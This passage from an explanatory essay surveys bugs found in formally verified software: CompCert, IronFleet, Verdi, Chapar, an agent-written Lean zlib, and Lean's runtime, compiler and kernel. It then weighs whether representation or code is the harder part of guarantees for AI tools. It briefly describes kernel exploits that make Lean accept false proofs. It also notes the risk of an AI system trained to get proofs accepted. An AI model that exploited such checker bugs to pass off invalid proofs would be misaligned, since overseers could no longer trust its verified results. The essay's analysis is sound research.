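Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on the number in a certain instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with the number −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such instructions, so no wrong code resulted. Both were errors of representation, and a proof based on the faulty model could not have revealed them.

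Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the optimising stage, which its developers had proved correct. The middle end accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, they tested the development version for six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors.

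In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
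| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |

Most of these bugs were in components of a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what users had to trust. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for these components, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They didn't search the operating system or the core of the verifier, so the study doesn't show that those parts were free of bugs.

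A case from April 2026 followed the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a Claude agent tested the program on about 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but the program crashed on a malformed archive because nobody had proved anything about the code that reads archive headers.

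The agent also found a serious bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far beyond the space it had reserved.

Compilers for proved code can also have bugs. A November thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, concerns a bug in Lean's compiler that gave wrong results for 64-bit subtraction. Even the expression 0 − x could trigger it. A theorem about a program containing this expression would have been true, but the running program would have computed something else. One participant suggested testing the compiler with random programs, much as Csmith does for C compilers.

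### Bugs in the proof checker

The proof assistant itself can be wrong. Lean relies on a small kernel that checks every proof, so bugs in the rest of the system can't make a false theorem pass. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Malicious code running in the same process could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Six days later, they fixed another bug, which worked even against Comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

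Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a bogus proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The bogus proof fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine proof takes 13 million lines.

A second checker provides some protection. The Lean project lists several independent kernels, including two written in Rust. One of these, nanoda, did not have the second July bug. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, constructed a proof that exploited both it and a different bug in nanoda, so both checkers accepted the proof. Nanoda's developers have since fixed their bug.

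To exploit the July bugs, someone must construct an invalid proof that the kernel accepts, and researchers proving their own explainer correct have no reason to do that. For them, a false assumption such as monotonicity is probably a much greater risk. Kernel bugs matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted person or an AI system trained to get proofs accepted.

### Whether representation is the hard part

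One could conclude from these cases that code is no longer the main obstacle to guarantees for AI. In CompCert, the distributed systems and the zlib program, testers found none of the errors that the proofs ruled out. Proofs are also getting easier to produce, as the zlib program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show.

A proof can't supply the statement to be proved or show that it's the right one. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, so all the difficulty lies in the proof. Nobody can write down the statement to prove for a pedestrian detector, and while people can write one down for a loan decision, they may disagree about whether it answers the applicant's question. Better proof tools won't settle that disagreement, because the applicant's question isn't a formal statement.

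A correct theorem can guarantee less than it seems to. The theorem about zlib would also hold for a program that copied its input without compressing it. Anyone who needs assurance that the program makes files smaller has to notice this gap and require a separate theorem about compression.

There are good reasons to doubt the conclusion, though. These studies covered software whose developers had already proved the code correct, so it's unsurprising that most of the remaining bugs were elsewhere. The software that most people use to train, verify and explain models has no such proof. The average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and the tie bug in PyXAI were both ordinary coding errors. The existing proofs also cover only very limited tools, such as an explainer for monotonic classifiers or a Dafny certifier for networks without biases.

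A proved design doesn't guarantee a correct program either. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes failures in programs based on Raft, a formally specified protocol for keeping servers consistent. Antithesis sells software testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found outside the proved protocols also support it.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the bugs. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One could call this an error of representation, because the formal model of the network was wrong, or an error in the code, because ordinary programming (resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates) would have made the assumption true. The 11 bugs in the outer layer support one side or the other depending on this classification.

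The claim that representation is the hard part is therefore convincing for tools whose code has been proved correct, and premature for other tools. Whether it holds also depends on the model. An explainer for a monotonic loan classifier with known feature ranges can run the deployed program directly, so the representation may be the easy part. For a large neural network that processes camera images, both the representation and the code are hard, and no certified explainer exists.
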